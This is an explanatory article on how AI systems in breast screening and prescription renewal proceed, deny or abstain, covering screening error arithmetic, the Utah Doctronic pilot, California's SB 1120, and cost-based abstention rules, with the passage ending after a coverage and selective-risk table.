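# Proceed, Deny or Abstain: Decision Outcomes for AI in High-Stakes Clinical Screening

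## What do proceed, deny and abstain mean in screening?

Screening is the testing of people who have no symptoms of a disease, to find it early enough for treatment to do more good. Many countries screen for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer. A programme identifies and invites eligible people, tests them, and refers those with an abnormal result for further examinations to establish whether they have the disease. It invites the others again after an agreed interval, such as two years. According to *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022), a programme works only if every step works, from the first invitation to treatment.

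In breast screening, AI software can read a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and compute a score for how suspicious it looks. The simplest design classifies an image as abnormal if its score is above a single cut-off and normal if it is below. Another design adds a third outcome, in which the system makes no decision and leaves the case to a clinician. "Proceed", "deny" and "abstain" are names for the three outcomes of this second design. They also apply to systems that check things other than images, such as a patient's request for more of a drug.

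### The errors of a screening test

A screening test sorts people into those who are more and less likely to have a disease, but does not diagnose it. The test can give a false positive, which is an abnormal result in a person without the disease, or a false negative, which is a normal result in a person who has it. The British government's guidance page *NHS population screening explained* states that both errors occur in any screening programme, and that a person with a low-chance result can still develop the condition later.

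Four measures describe how often these errors happen:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease to whom the test gives an abnormal result.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease to whom the test gives a normal result.
- Prevalence is the share of the tested people who have the disease. It is a property of the population, whatever the test.
- Positive predictive value is the share of abnormal results that are correct, i.e. the chance that a person with an abnormal result has the disease.

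The last of these follows from the other three:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For example, suppose 10,000 people attend screening, 1% of them have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Have the disease | Do not have the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 90 true positives | 495 false positives | 585 |
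| Normal result | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five people receive a false alarm for every person whose disease the test detects, even though the test correctly clears 95 of every 100 healthy people. This happens because the healthy group is so large that 5% of it outnumbers 90% of the sick group. If 10% of the population had the disease, the same test would produce 900 true positives and 450 false positives, so two-thirds of abnormal results would be correct.

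A prevalence of 1% is realistic for breast screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI in mammography, found a prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening visits.

The invented sensitivity of 90%, however, is generous. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader in the original screening. Both sensitivities look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that surfaced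 long after the visit as misses. Among 10,000 women at 1% prevalence, the AI would find about 10 more cancers than the first reader but, because its specificity is 0.9 percentage points lower, would also raise about 89 more false alarms.

In screening, recall means calling a person back for further tests after an abnormal result. (Machine-learning papers use the word to mean sensitivity.) People with false positives are recalled unnecessarily. The harms WHO lists are anxiety, complications of unnecessary investigations, such as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy, and extra load on diagnostic services that are often already short of capacity. A false negative can lead the patient or the doctor to disregard a later symptom, which delays the diagnosis. Even a true positive can do harm. Some cancers would never have troubled the person, but nobody can tell which ones, so the programme has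 to offer treatment for all of them. Because of this problem, called overdiagnosis, finding an additional cancer does not always help the patient.

### The guarded action

Proceed, deny and abstain are the three possible outcomes when the next step in a person's care depends on a screening system's decision. Proceed means the system allows that step. Deny means it refuses the step because the evidence shows that a condition for it is not met. Abstain means it makes no decision because the evidence is insufficient or the case is beyond its competence. Sensitivity and specificity describe whether a result is right, but not what happens to the person next.

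An abstention leaves the person's case undecided, so the case has to be escalated, which means passing it to a clinician with the authority to decide it, called the reviewer. Unlike a denial, which requires a finding against the action, an abstention requires only that there is no sufficient finding either way.

In mammography, the guarded action is returning the woman to routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. The study's AI system predicted "confident normal" for some images, which corresponds to proceed, and "confident suspicious" for others, which corresponds to deny. It abstained by making no prediction where it was not confident.

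Drug renewal is a different sort of check, in which the guarded action is renewing a prescription. The patients already have a diagnosis and a prescription, so it is not screening in WHO's sense, but the system still has to go through many requests and pick out the ones that should not go ahead unexamined. The best-documented case is a pilot in the US state of Utah, where the company Doctronic has used an AI system since January 2026 to handle requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions.

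Doctronic set out the procedure in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that holds data on dispensed prescriptions. It then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that were due. If the answers satisfy the clinical guidelines, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The system escalates the case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or raises a safety concern, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose.

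The system must refuse some requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that there are "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. More information from the patient would not change the refusal.

| | Mammography | Drug renewal |
|---|---|---|
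| Guarded action | Return to routine screening | Renewal of an existing prescription |
| Proceed | Confident normal result | Renew |
| Deny | Confident suspicious result | Refuse |
| Abstain | No verdict | Pass to a physician |

A single drug list can call for more than one of these outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, so that every request for it would be denied. For three drugs that reduce blood clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), it proposed questions before each refill about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned operations and similar concerns. One "yes" would send the request to a physician. Unusual bruising is a reason for someone to review the request before the drug is renewed, but it does not show that the patient should stop taking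 the drug, and stopping has dangers of its own.

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that it escalated the other 28% to a physician, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* uses both "denial" and "escalation" for the same group. A reader who sees only "denial" could conclude that the system turned away more than a quarter of the patients.

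### Why "proceed" is not always good news

In the mammography example, proceed means that the woman hears her result is normal and goes home. If that decision is wrong, it is a false negative, and a cancer keeps growing. A wrong deny decision is a false positive.

This depends on which action the system guards. Suppose a programme used the same software on the same images to guard recall, so that no woman came back for further tests unless the system released the recall. The system would then proceed on the suspicious images, and a wrong decision to proceed would be a false alarm. In the count of 10,000 people above, a system that guards the return to routine screening proceeds 9,415 times and is wrong in 10 of them, about 0.1%. A system that guards recall proceeds 585 times and is wrong in 495 of them, about 85%, even though the test is the same. An error rate for the cases in which a system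 proceeds therefore means little unless the reader knows which action the system guards.

In drug renewal, proceed gives patients the drug they asked for, but it may no longer suit them, perhaps because their kidneys have weakened or another doctor has started a medicine that interacts with it. Denial also carries a risk, because a patient without a renewal may stop treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites published estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and argues that any safety analysis has to weigh this harm against the risks of the AI. The figure covers every reason for missed medicine, including cost. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, though his company sells a product to address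 that difficulty. Still, in both examples, refusing an action has consequences for the patient.

### Advice and automatic effect

The three outcomes carry different risks depending on whether they take effect without a human. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on the adoption of AI in diagnosis, distinguishes assistive tools, which involve a human in the analysis and the decision, from autonomous tools, which operate without one. Its example of an autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes.

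With an advisory system, a wrong ruling harms the patient only if the clinician accepts it or is distracted by it from something important. An abstention adds little work, because the clinician was going to examine the case anyway and now does so without a suggestion. PRAIM used an advisory system, and radiologists were trained to interpret its recommendations. With an automatic system, a wrong ruling reaches the patient unless a later check catches it. An abstention creates work that would not otherwise exist, and its value depends on the arrangements for a reviewer to take the case.

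A system can move from the first type to the second without changing its outcomes, and the Utah plan provides for this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains the plan's phases to the medical licensing board, which had asked state officials to suspend the pilot. In phase one, a physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the system's decision to proceed is only advice. In phase two, the prescription goes out first and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check a random sample.

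The accounts of these stages do not fully agree. In its proposal, Doctronic promised review before transmission for the first 250 patients, whereas the Utah Department of Commerce tied the end of phase one to consistent safety. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, much less review than officials described to the board. The difference matters because a ruling to proceed first takes effect by itself in phase two. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

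## How does a denial differ from an abstention?

Suppose a man asks an AI system to renew his blood pressure tablets, and it does not. It may have denied the request because the drug is not on the list of those it may renew, or abstained because he could not remember the result of his last kidney test. He has no new tablets in either case, but what the system's operator owes him depends on whether the system denied the request or abstained.

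| | Deny | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| What the outcome asserts | The case fails a condition for the action | The evidence, or the system's competence, does not settle the case |
| Reason owed to the patient | Which condition failed, on what evidence, and how to appeal | What is missing or why a clinician has to look, and when to expect a decision |
| Whether the case stays open | No, unless the patient appeals or applies again | Yes, until someone rules on it |
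| Who is responsible next | The patient and their own doctor, who need another plan | The operator, who has to obtain what is missing or find a reviewer |
| What new evidence would change | Nothing, unless it overturns the finding | It could settle the case either way |

A denial and an abstention are easiest to tell apart by how new evidence affects them. A normal kidney test could turn the man's abstention into a renewal, and a bad one could turn it into a denial. If he is denied because the drug is not on the list, no kidney test would change the denial.

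The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) governs utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether a treatment that a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Although this is not screening, the insurer also has to approve the request, refuse it or leave it open. When it refuses, it must give the patient a written explanation with the criteria it used, the clinical reasons and how to file a grievance. It must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

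The insurer may instead be unable to decide in time because it is missing information, has to consult an expert or needs the patient to have another test. It must then tell the patient and the doctor in writing that it cannot decide, what it still needs, and when it expects to decide. Once the information arrives, it has five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.

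### Failing to accept is not rejecting

Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, puts the distinction in mathematical form. Each case has a value v, which can be the probability that it meets the conditions for acceptance. A two-way decision compares v with a single threshold, so failing to accept a case is the same as rejecting it. A three-way decision has two thresholds, α and β, with β below α:

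- accept if v ≥ α
- reject if v ≤ β
- make no commitment if β < v < α

For example, let v be the probability that a renewal is safe, and set α at 0.95 and β at 0.20. A request with v = 0.70 is not safe enough to accept, but a 70% chance that it is safe is a poor reason to declare it unsafe. A single threshold of 0.95 would reject both this request and one with v = 0.05. The right values of α and β depend on how harmful each kind of error is.

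In Yao's account, making no commitment means deferring the decision to a stage with more information. He gives the example of a doctor who treats some patients, decides not to treat others, and orders tests for the rest. Each later stage handles only the cases the previous one left undecided. Early stages typically set the thresholds for acceptance and rejection further apart because better evidence is still to come. The final stage has a single threshold, so every case ends in acceptance or rejection.

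Yao also counts the cost of reaching a decision. Suppose 100 requests arrive, an automatic check costs 1 unit per request, and a physician's review costs 20. Sending every request straight to physicians costs 2,000. If the automatic check settles 70 requests first, the total falls to 100 + 30 × 20 = 700. If it settles only 3, the total is 100 + 97 × 20 = 2,040, which is 40 more than without the check.

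The University of Regina's *A Theory of Three-way Decisions* describes three-way decision-making as "trisecting-and-acting", which means dividing cases into three groups and designing a strategy for each, including the undecided group. However, a value of 0.5 does not show which strategy a case needs, because it can result from strong evidence on both sides or from almost no evidence.

### When "abstain" is one more label

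In *Abstaining machine learning*, the philosopher Daniela Schuster (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A case is ambiguous if the evidence supports more than one answer, such as a tumour whose measurements fall where benign and malignant tumours overlap. A case is an outlier if it is too unlike the examples the model was trained on, such as a picture of a cat given to a program that identifies dog breeds.

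She then asks whether a machine that abstains does the same thing as a person who suspends judgement, which means taking a neutral position on a question instead of believing one of the answers. Her reply depends on how the developers built the abstention:

- With an attached check, one part of the system answers "benign or malignant?" and another part answers "is that certain enough?", usually by comparing a certainty score with a threshold. The check can also run first and stop unfamiliar inputs before the model classifies them.
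- With labelled abstention, people mark some training examples "abstain", and the model learns this label in the same way as "benign" and "malignant".
- With unlabelled abstention, every training example is either benign or malignant, but the model may decline to choose. Training assigns a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and something in between, say 0.2, for abstaining. The model then does best to abstain whenever the likelier answer has less than an 80% chance of being right.

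Schuster argues that labelled abstention is not suspension of judgement. Suspending judgement means selecting none of the defined answers, but labelled abstention makes "abstain" one of them. The training penalty for missing an "abstain" example is conceptually the same as for calling a benign tumour malignant. The output therefore asserts that the case belongs to the "abstain" class, which makes it more like a denial than the name suggests. Schuster thinks an attached check also falls short of suspension, because it answers a question about the prediction rather than the tumour. She considers unlabelled abstention the closest to suspension, since the model opts out while the correct answer remains either benign or malignant.

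She adds that, in practice, people often cannot tell in advance which examples a model will get wrong, and that cases that are hard for an algorithm are often easy for an expert. A model trained on people's labels may therefore abstain on the cases people find hard and rule on cases where it is unreliable.

For the patient, how the case is handled matters more than its philosophical status. If "abstain" sends a mammogram to a radiologist, the woman gets the same review however the model was trained. Some labels are also plainly right, because a badly blurred image needs to be retaken whoever reads it. The objection matters more to the reviewer, who should not assume that a labelled abstention measures the model's chance of error. The objection is also limited in scope, since Schuster discusses classifiers with a fixed set of answers and leaves out generative AI, which Doctronic uses in Utah.

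### What happens if nobody reviews the case?

An abstention keeps a case open only if someone eventually decides it. If no one does, the outcome depends on what the software does by default with a request that has waited too long.

In an invented case, a woman with an irregular heartbeat takes the anti-clotting drug apixaban to lower her risk of a stroke. On Friday, with five days of tablets left, she asks for a renewal and reports unusual bruising. The system abstains and places the request in a physician's queue, where nobody opens it.

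Her tablets run out on Wednesday, and if unreviewed requests lapse after seven days, her request expires on Friday. She stops taking the drug, though nobody has found that she should, and her risk of a stroke rises. The lapse has the same effect as a denial, but she gets no reason and no ruling that she could appeal.

If a timeout releases unreviewed requests after three days, the abstention becomes an approval, and the pharmacy receives the prescription on Monday even though she reported a symptom that should have prompted a review. This does no harm if the bruising is harmless. But if it is a sign that her dose has become too high, she may keep bleeding, with another 90 days of tablets to take.

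Suppose 100 such requests go unreviewed, and a physician would have renewed 90 and stopped 10. Letting the requests lapse wrongly withholds the drug from 90 people, while renewing them at the timeout wrongly supplies it to 10. Renewing at the timeout causes fewer errors but isn't necessarily safer, because a serious bleed and a short gap in treatment do different amounts of harm. The error rate for the system's own rulings excludes both kinds of error, because the system ruled on none of the 100 requests.

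In breast screening, an abstention that lapses can instead become a proceed. A woman whose images wait unread is not recalled, so she may assume they were normal, and a cancer could be missed.

Under the Californian law, an insurer that will be late with a decision has to announce the delay, and the regulator can fine it for each missed deadline. The section on deadlines does not turn an overdue request into an approval or a denial.

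### Asking for information and handing over

The system can resolve an abstention either by asking for missing information and then ruling, or by handing the case to a clinician. Asking is appropriate if a specific piece of information would settle the case and somebody can supply it. Handing over is appropriate if no such information exists, or if weighing the evidence is beyond the system's competence. Decide, Ask, or Defer, an experiment with language models, makes the same distinction.

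In the apixaban case, the system should ask for the date and result of the last kidney test, but it should hand the bruising over to a physician because someone may need to examine the woman. Physicians would spend time looking up dates on laboratory reports if the system handed over everything. A system that only asks may keep questioning a patient who does not know the answer, and the request may lapse while it waits.

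In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians, what a reviewer should see on the screen after a handover. The clinicians read two scenarios in which an AI prescribing system had escalated a case. In one, the case was ambiguous, with several reasonable treatments and no clear favourite in the medical literature. In the other, the model had too little data on similar cases.

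| What the screen should show | Ambiguous case | Model lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation, only the clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues call the option without a recommendation "abstention". This is narrower than abstaining from the case, because the system had already passed the case on in both scenarios. They favour abstention when the model lacks knowledge, because the model then has no sound basis for a recommendation and clinicians tend to defer even to wrong recommendations.

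The clinicians' preferences moved in that direction, but fewer than half chose to see only the data, and some wrote that they wanted both. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. The survey also measured what clinicians say they want, which may differ from what helps them decide correctly.

### Rules that reserve refusal for a clinician

Some rules let software approve a request but allow only a clinician to refuse it. The best-known example is SB 1120, in force since January 2025, under which AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on those grounds.

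California's law requires the clinician to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, so signing the software's conclusion is not enough. This is stricter than the ban on denials made solely by AI that West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes. The law also bans delay, so an insurer cannot safely avoid the rule by having its software leave requests undecided.

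The law is less explicit about letting software approve requests. It doesn't list approval among the things software may not do, and another clause lets the insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. But the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which, read literally, would include a favourable one.

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, adopted a similar division in its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services announced the model in June 2025 and planned to run it in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a request does not meet the coverage rules. The companies are paid a share of the spending their reviews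 prevent, so they have a reason to want more refusals.

### How Utah divides the outcomes

Utah's arrangement with Doctronic has a similar structure, although it concerns prescribing and not payment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with the possibility of one extension of up to another 12. The company's attached proposal leads to four results:

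| Situation | Result | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment supports renewal | Renewal | The pharmacist, after a physician's approval in phase one |
| The drug is not on the approved list | Refusal | The patient, who has to see a clinician |
| The case is complex, the information conflicts or the symptoms suggest a complication | Handover | A physician |
| The system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription | A message that it cannot help, with a support address | The patient |

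The AI can therefore refuse a drug outside its remit, but under the proposal it cannot refuse a listed drug on clinical grounds. It has to pass any clinical doubts to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one after the AI has approved it.

The proposal is weakest in its handling of failed verification. An unreadable photograph does not show that the renewal would be unsafe, so the system has in effect abstained. But no reviewer receives the case, and it ends unless the patient writes to technical support. It would be more natural to ask for a better photograph. Under the proposal, a physician attends to urgent cases immediately, but other handovers have no deadline, and the proposal does not specify what happens if no physician responds.

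The reporting rules require Doctronic to state each month how many requests the AI accepted, how many it denied, and how often physicians agreed. They don't require a separate count of handovers, so the official figures could lead readers to confuse handovers with denials, as the press reports do.

### Should refusal be harder than approval?

The case for treating approvals and refusals differently is strong in insurance. A doctor who knows the patient has already requested the treatment, so an approval by software follows the doctor's judgement, and a mistaken one mostly costs money. A refusal overrides the doctor and may leave the patient without care. The California State Senate published the supporters' argument that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's history and needs. A named clinician can also explain a refusal and reconsider it. The stakes are considerable because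 insurers in California denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today, though this figure does not show how many denials involved AI.

The argument is weaker for drug renewal, because a clinician may not have assessed the patient since the last prescription and, from phase two, no clinician checks the renewal before it goes out. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, only 23.5% of clinicians supported renewals without a clinician's sign-off for low-risk drugs and patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported them for patients with complex conditions.

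The same rule could do harm in breast screening. If software could send women home but only a radiologist could recall them, radiologists would review the software's false alarms but not the cancers it missed. It makes more sense to let only clinicians make whichever decision would do serious harm that later checks are unlikely to catch. That decision is usually a refusal in insurance, but in screening it is often sending the patient home.

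One argument against the asymmetry is that it delays correct refusals and takes clinicians' time away from uncertain cases. If a drug isn't on the list, an immediate answer and directions to a clinic help the patient more than a place in a queue. Utah's agreement allows this, and SB 1120 restricts only decisions about medical necessity.

Another objection is that the clinician's sign-off may become routine. If a physician approves proposed refusals without opening the records, the patient receives the software's decision under a doctor's name. LaRocco and colleagues warn of arrangements in which the clinician is liable for what the AI does. SB 1120 requires a real review but sets no minimum time for it, so compliance is hard to judge from the signature alone.

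Some critics would go further and remove the clinician from more decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a JAMA article co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI, so keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. If they are right about a task, reserving refusals for clinicians would add errors as well as delay. But this has to be shown for each task by comparing the software's refusals with the decisions clinicians reach after a proper review.

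## Why should a system be allowed to abstain, and when?

A system that must decide every case will sometimes decide when the evidence supports neither answer. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) opens with a general practitioner whose patient has unusual symptoms. The doctor can make a diagnosis that may be wrong, possibly with catastrophic results, or refer the patient to a specialist, which is safer but takes time and resources. Abstaining makes sense when the harm it prevents outweighs the time and resources the referral takes.

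A better model would not always remove the need to abstain. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that more training data does not help where sick and healthy people produce the same measurements, because the data lack the information needed to tell them apart. More data also does not help if the model is too simple for the pattern, such as a model that can only draw a straight line between two groups when separating them requires a curve. A more flexible model could draw the curve, but it often needs more data and is more likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

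### Where the third option comes from

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), by the statistician Abraham Wald, describes a test in which, after each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation. An inspector checking a batch of light bulbs this way can stop early if the batch is clearly good or bad, and continues only while it is in doubt.

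C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters. Worn type can make one letter look like another, so a machine that always picks a letter will make mistakes. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each consequence of the machine's decisions and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting characters, which means declining to read them, and how the error rate depends on the share rejected. Engineers still call this the reject option, although it corresponds to abstaining rather than denying.

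In medicine, the best-known version comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two probabilities of disease at which a doctor's best choice changes. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

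For example, suppose a doctor would treat anyone with more than a 50% chance of having the disease, and a patient's chance is 90%. If an abnormal test result would raise that chance to 97% and a normal one would lower it to 75%, the doctor would treat the patient either way. The test cannot change the decision, so the patient should not have to have it. The same reasoning applies when the third option is a clinician's review instead of a test.

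### When does abstaining cost less than ruling?

Take the mammography example, in which the guarded action is a return to routine screening. Let p be the probability that the woman has cancer, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and A the cost of abstaining. Correct rulings cost nothing. For now, assume that the reviewer is always right, so that A covers only the time and delay of the review. The expected cost of each outcome, i.e. the average over many women with the same p, is:

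- proceed: pM
- deny, which means recalling her: (1 − p)F
- abstain: A

Proceeding is cheaper than abstaining if pM < A, or p < A/M. Recalling her is cheaper than abstaining if (1 − p)F < A, or p > 1 − A/F. The system should therefore abstain when

A/M < p < 1 − A/F

If M = 100, F = 5 and A = 1, the system should abstain when the probability is between 0.01 and 0.80, as the expected costs for four women show.

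| Probability of cancer | Proceed | Recall | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Proceed |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Recall |

The range is not centred on 0.5 because a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Even if a system calculates a 95% probability that a woman is healthy, it should not send her home by itself.

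As the penalty for abstaining, A, rises, the range shrinks from both ends. With A = 3 it runs from 0.03 to 0.40. The ends meet when A = MF/(M + F), which is 500/105, or about 4.76. Above that value the system should never abstain, and should recall every woman whose probability of cancer exceeds 0.048. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives the same limit on A from the ROC curve, which shows a classifier's false-alarm rate at each level of sensitivity.

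If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the system abstains when p is between A and 1 − A, which is Chow's rule for two classes. With the abstention penalty of 0.2 mentioned earlier, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96 then does not change the decision. The system therefore does not need an exact probability for each patient, as long as it places that probability on the correct side of both limits.

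### What if the reviewer makes mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer never errs. If such a review carries a loss of 0.5, the system should abstain when the probability of cancer is between 0.005 and 0.90, so it refers nearly every woman with a noticeable chance of cancer to the reviewer.

Now suppose the reviewer misses 20% of cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women. The cost of abstaining then includes these errors, and it depends on p:

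0.5 + (0.20 × 100)p + (0.05 × 5)(1 − p) = 0.75 + 19.75p

Proceeding has a lower expected loss than abstaining if 100p < 0.75 + 19.75p, so the lower limit for abstaining is 0.75/80.25, or about 0.009. Recalling the woman has a lower expected loss than abstaining if 5(1 − p) < 0.75 + 19.75p, so the upper limit is 4.25/24.75, or about 0.17. The lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit falls from 0.90 to 0.17.

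Suppose 100 women each have a 50% chance of cancer. If the system recalls all of them, 50 healthy women get false alarms, at a cost of 250. If it passes them all to the reviewer, false alarms fall to two or three, but the reviewer sends home 10 women with cancer. Those misses cost 1,000, and the reviews and false alarms bring the total to about 1,060. Reviewing a likely case can spare a healthy woman a recall, but the reviewer may also overturn a correct recall. The system should therefore recall likely cases directly and pass to the reviewer only women whose chance of cancer is low but not negligible.

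The upper limit depends heavily on the reviewer's miss rate. With a reviewer who missed only 2% of cancers, the limit would be about 0.63. The example also assumes that the reviewer misses the same share of cancers at every p. If cancers that look obvious to the software also look obvious to the reviewer, the reviewer will miss fewer of them, and the case for bypassing the review is weaker. How often real reviewers err has to be measured.

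Pietraszek allows for such a reviewer by giving abstention one cost for sick people and another for healthy people, which are 20.5 and 0.75 in the example. His condition for abstention to be worthwhile is that the first cost divided by M, plus the second divided by F, is at most 1. Here the sum is 0.205 + 0.15 = 0.355, so abstaining is still worthwhile for some women even though the reviewer misses one cancer in five.

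### Learning to defer

This calculation compares the machine with the person who would take over. Researchers call methods that train a system to make this comparison "learning to defer". *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a simple version, which automates a patient's diagnosis only if the model's expected error is lower than the human's. A developer can estimate the human's error from the clinician's record with similar patients, or train a second model to predict where experts will disagree.

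This can lead to different choices from a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose that all errors are equally harmful and a review adds almost no burden. If the machine is correct for 90% of patients in one group and the clinician for 85%, the machine should decide. If the machine is correct for 97% of patients in another group and the clinician for 99%, the machine should abstain. A system that abstained whenever its confidence was below 95% would abstain in the first group and decide in the second.

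Liu and colleagues tested their own method on diagnosis rather than screening, using hospital records and chest X-rays. In one task, neural networks read 13,805 discharge summaries to determine whether the patient had had a heart attack. A network that classified every patient had an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The new method deferred 38% of patients to a human expert and scored 0.88 on the rest. An earlier learning-to-defer method, which did not use the network's uncertainty, had to defer 55% to reach the same score.

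The experiment is weaker evidence about how the network compares with people. The training procedure gave deferral the same weight for every patient, and the researchers' overall score counted every deferred patient as correctly diagnosed. The results therefore show where the network was weak, but not where a clinician would have done better. The researchers also discarded most of the records without a heart attack, which artificially raised the share with one to 45%. In screening, where perhaps one person in 100 has the disease, deferring the same share of patients could give a very different result.

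### Who sets the costs?

The values of M, F and A depend partly on medical facts and partly on judgements about how bad each outcome is. Compared with the first reader in the British test described earlier, Google's system raised about nine extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found. It is the better choice only for someone who considers a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

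*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that methods of this kind rely on costs that are usually unknown in practice. These costs can't be reliably inferred from doctors' decisions, because doctors do not reliably follow the rule, according to *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* by Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024). This paper reviews 95 articles on other accounts of how people set their thresholds. Of the 68 articles that named a theory, 24 discussed regret, meaning the wish to avoid a decision that one would later be sorry for. The review cites a study of decisions about pulmonary embolism and acute myeloid leukaemia in which expected costs and benefits predicted physicians' actions less well than theories that included regret or intuition. This does not refute the rule, which is about what should be done, but it does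 mean that a programme has to choose its costs openly.

Pietraszek offers two alternatives for programmes that cannot assign a cost to abstaining. They can cap the share of abstentions at what reviewers can handle, then minimise the cost of errors among the remaining cases. If 1,000 images arrive each day and radiologists can review 150, the system may abstain on 15%. Or they can set a maximum cost of errors and find the system that meets it with the fewest abstentions. A cap is easy to plan for, but it reflects staffing rather than patients' needs. When radiologists are on leave, the system has to decide the cases of women it would otherwise have referred for review.

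The rule also works only if p is accurate. If the software gives a woman a 0.8% chance of cancer but the true figure for women like her is 2%, it will send her home with an expected loss of 2, when the loss from abstaining would have been 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images of the ground.

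### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe how an abstaining system performs on the cases it keeps:

- coverage = cases with a ruling / all cases
- selective risk = wrong rulings / cases with a ruling

A developer can usually lower the selective risk by lowering the coverage. Suppose a system reads 1,000 images and sorts them by the certainty of its predictions. It could then rule on all of them or only on those with the most certain predictions.

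| Coverage | Cases ruled on | Wrong rulings | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

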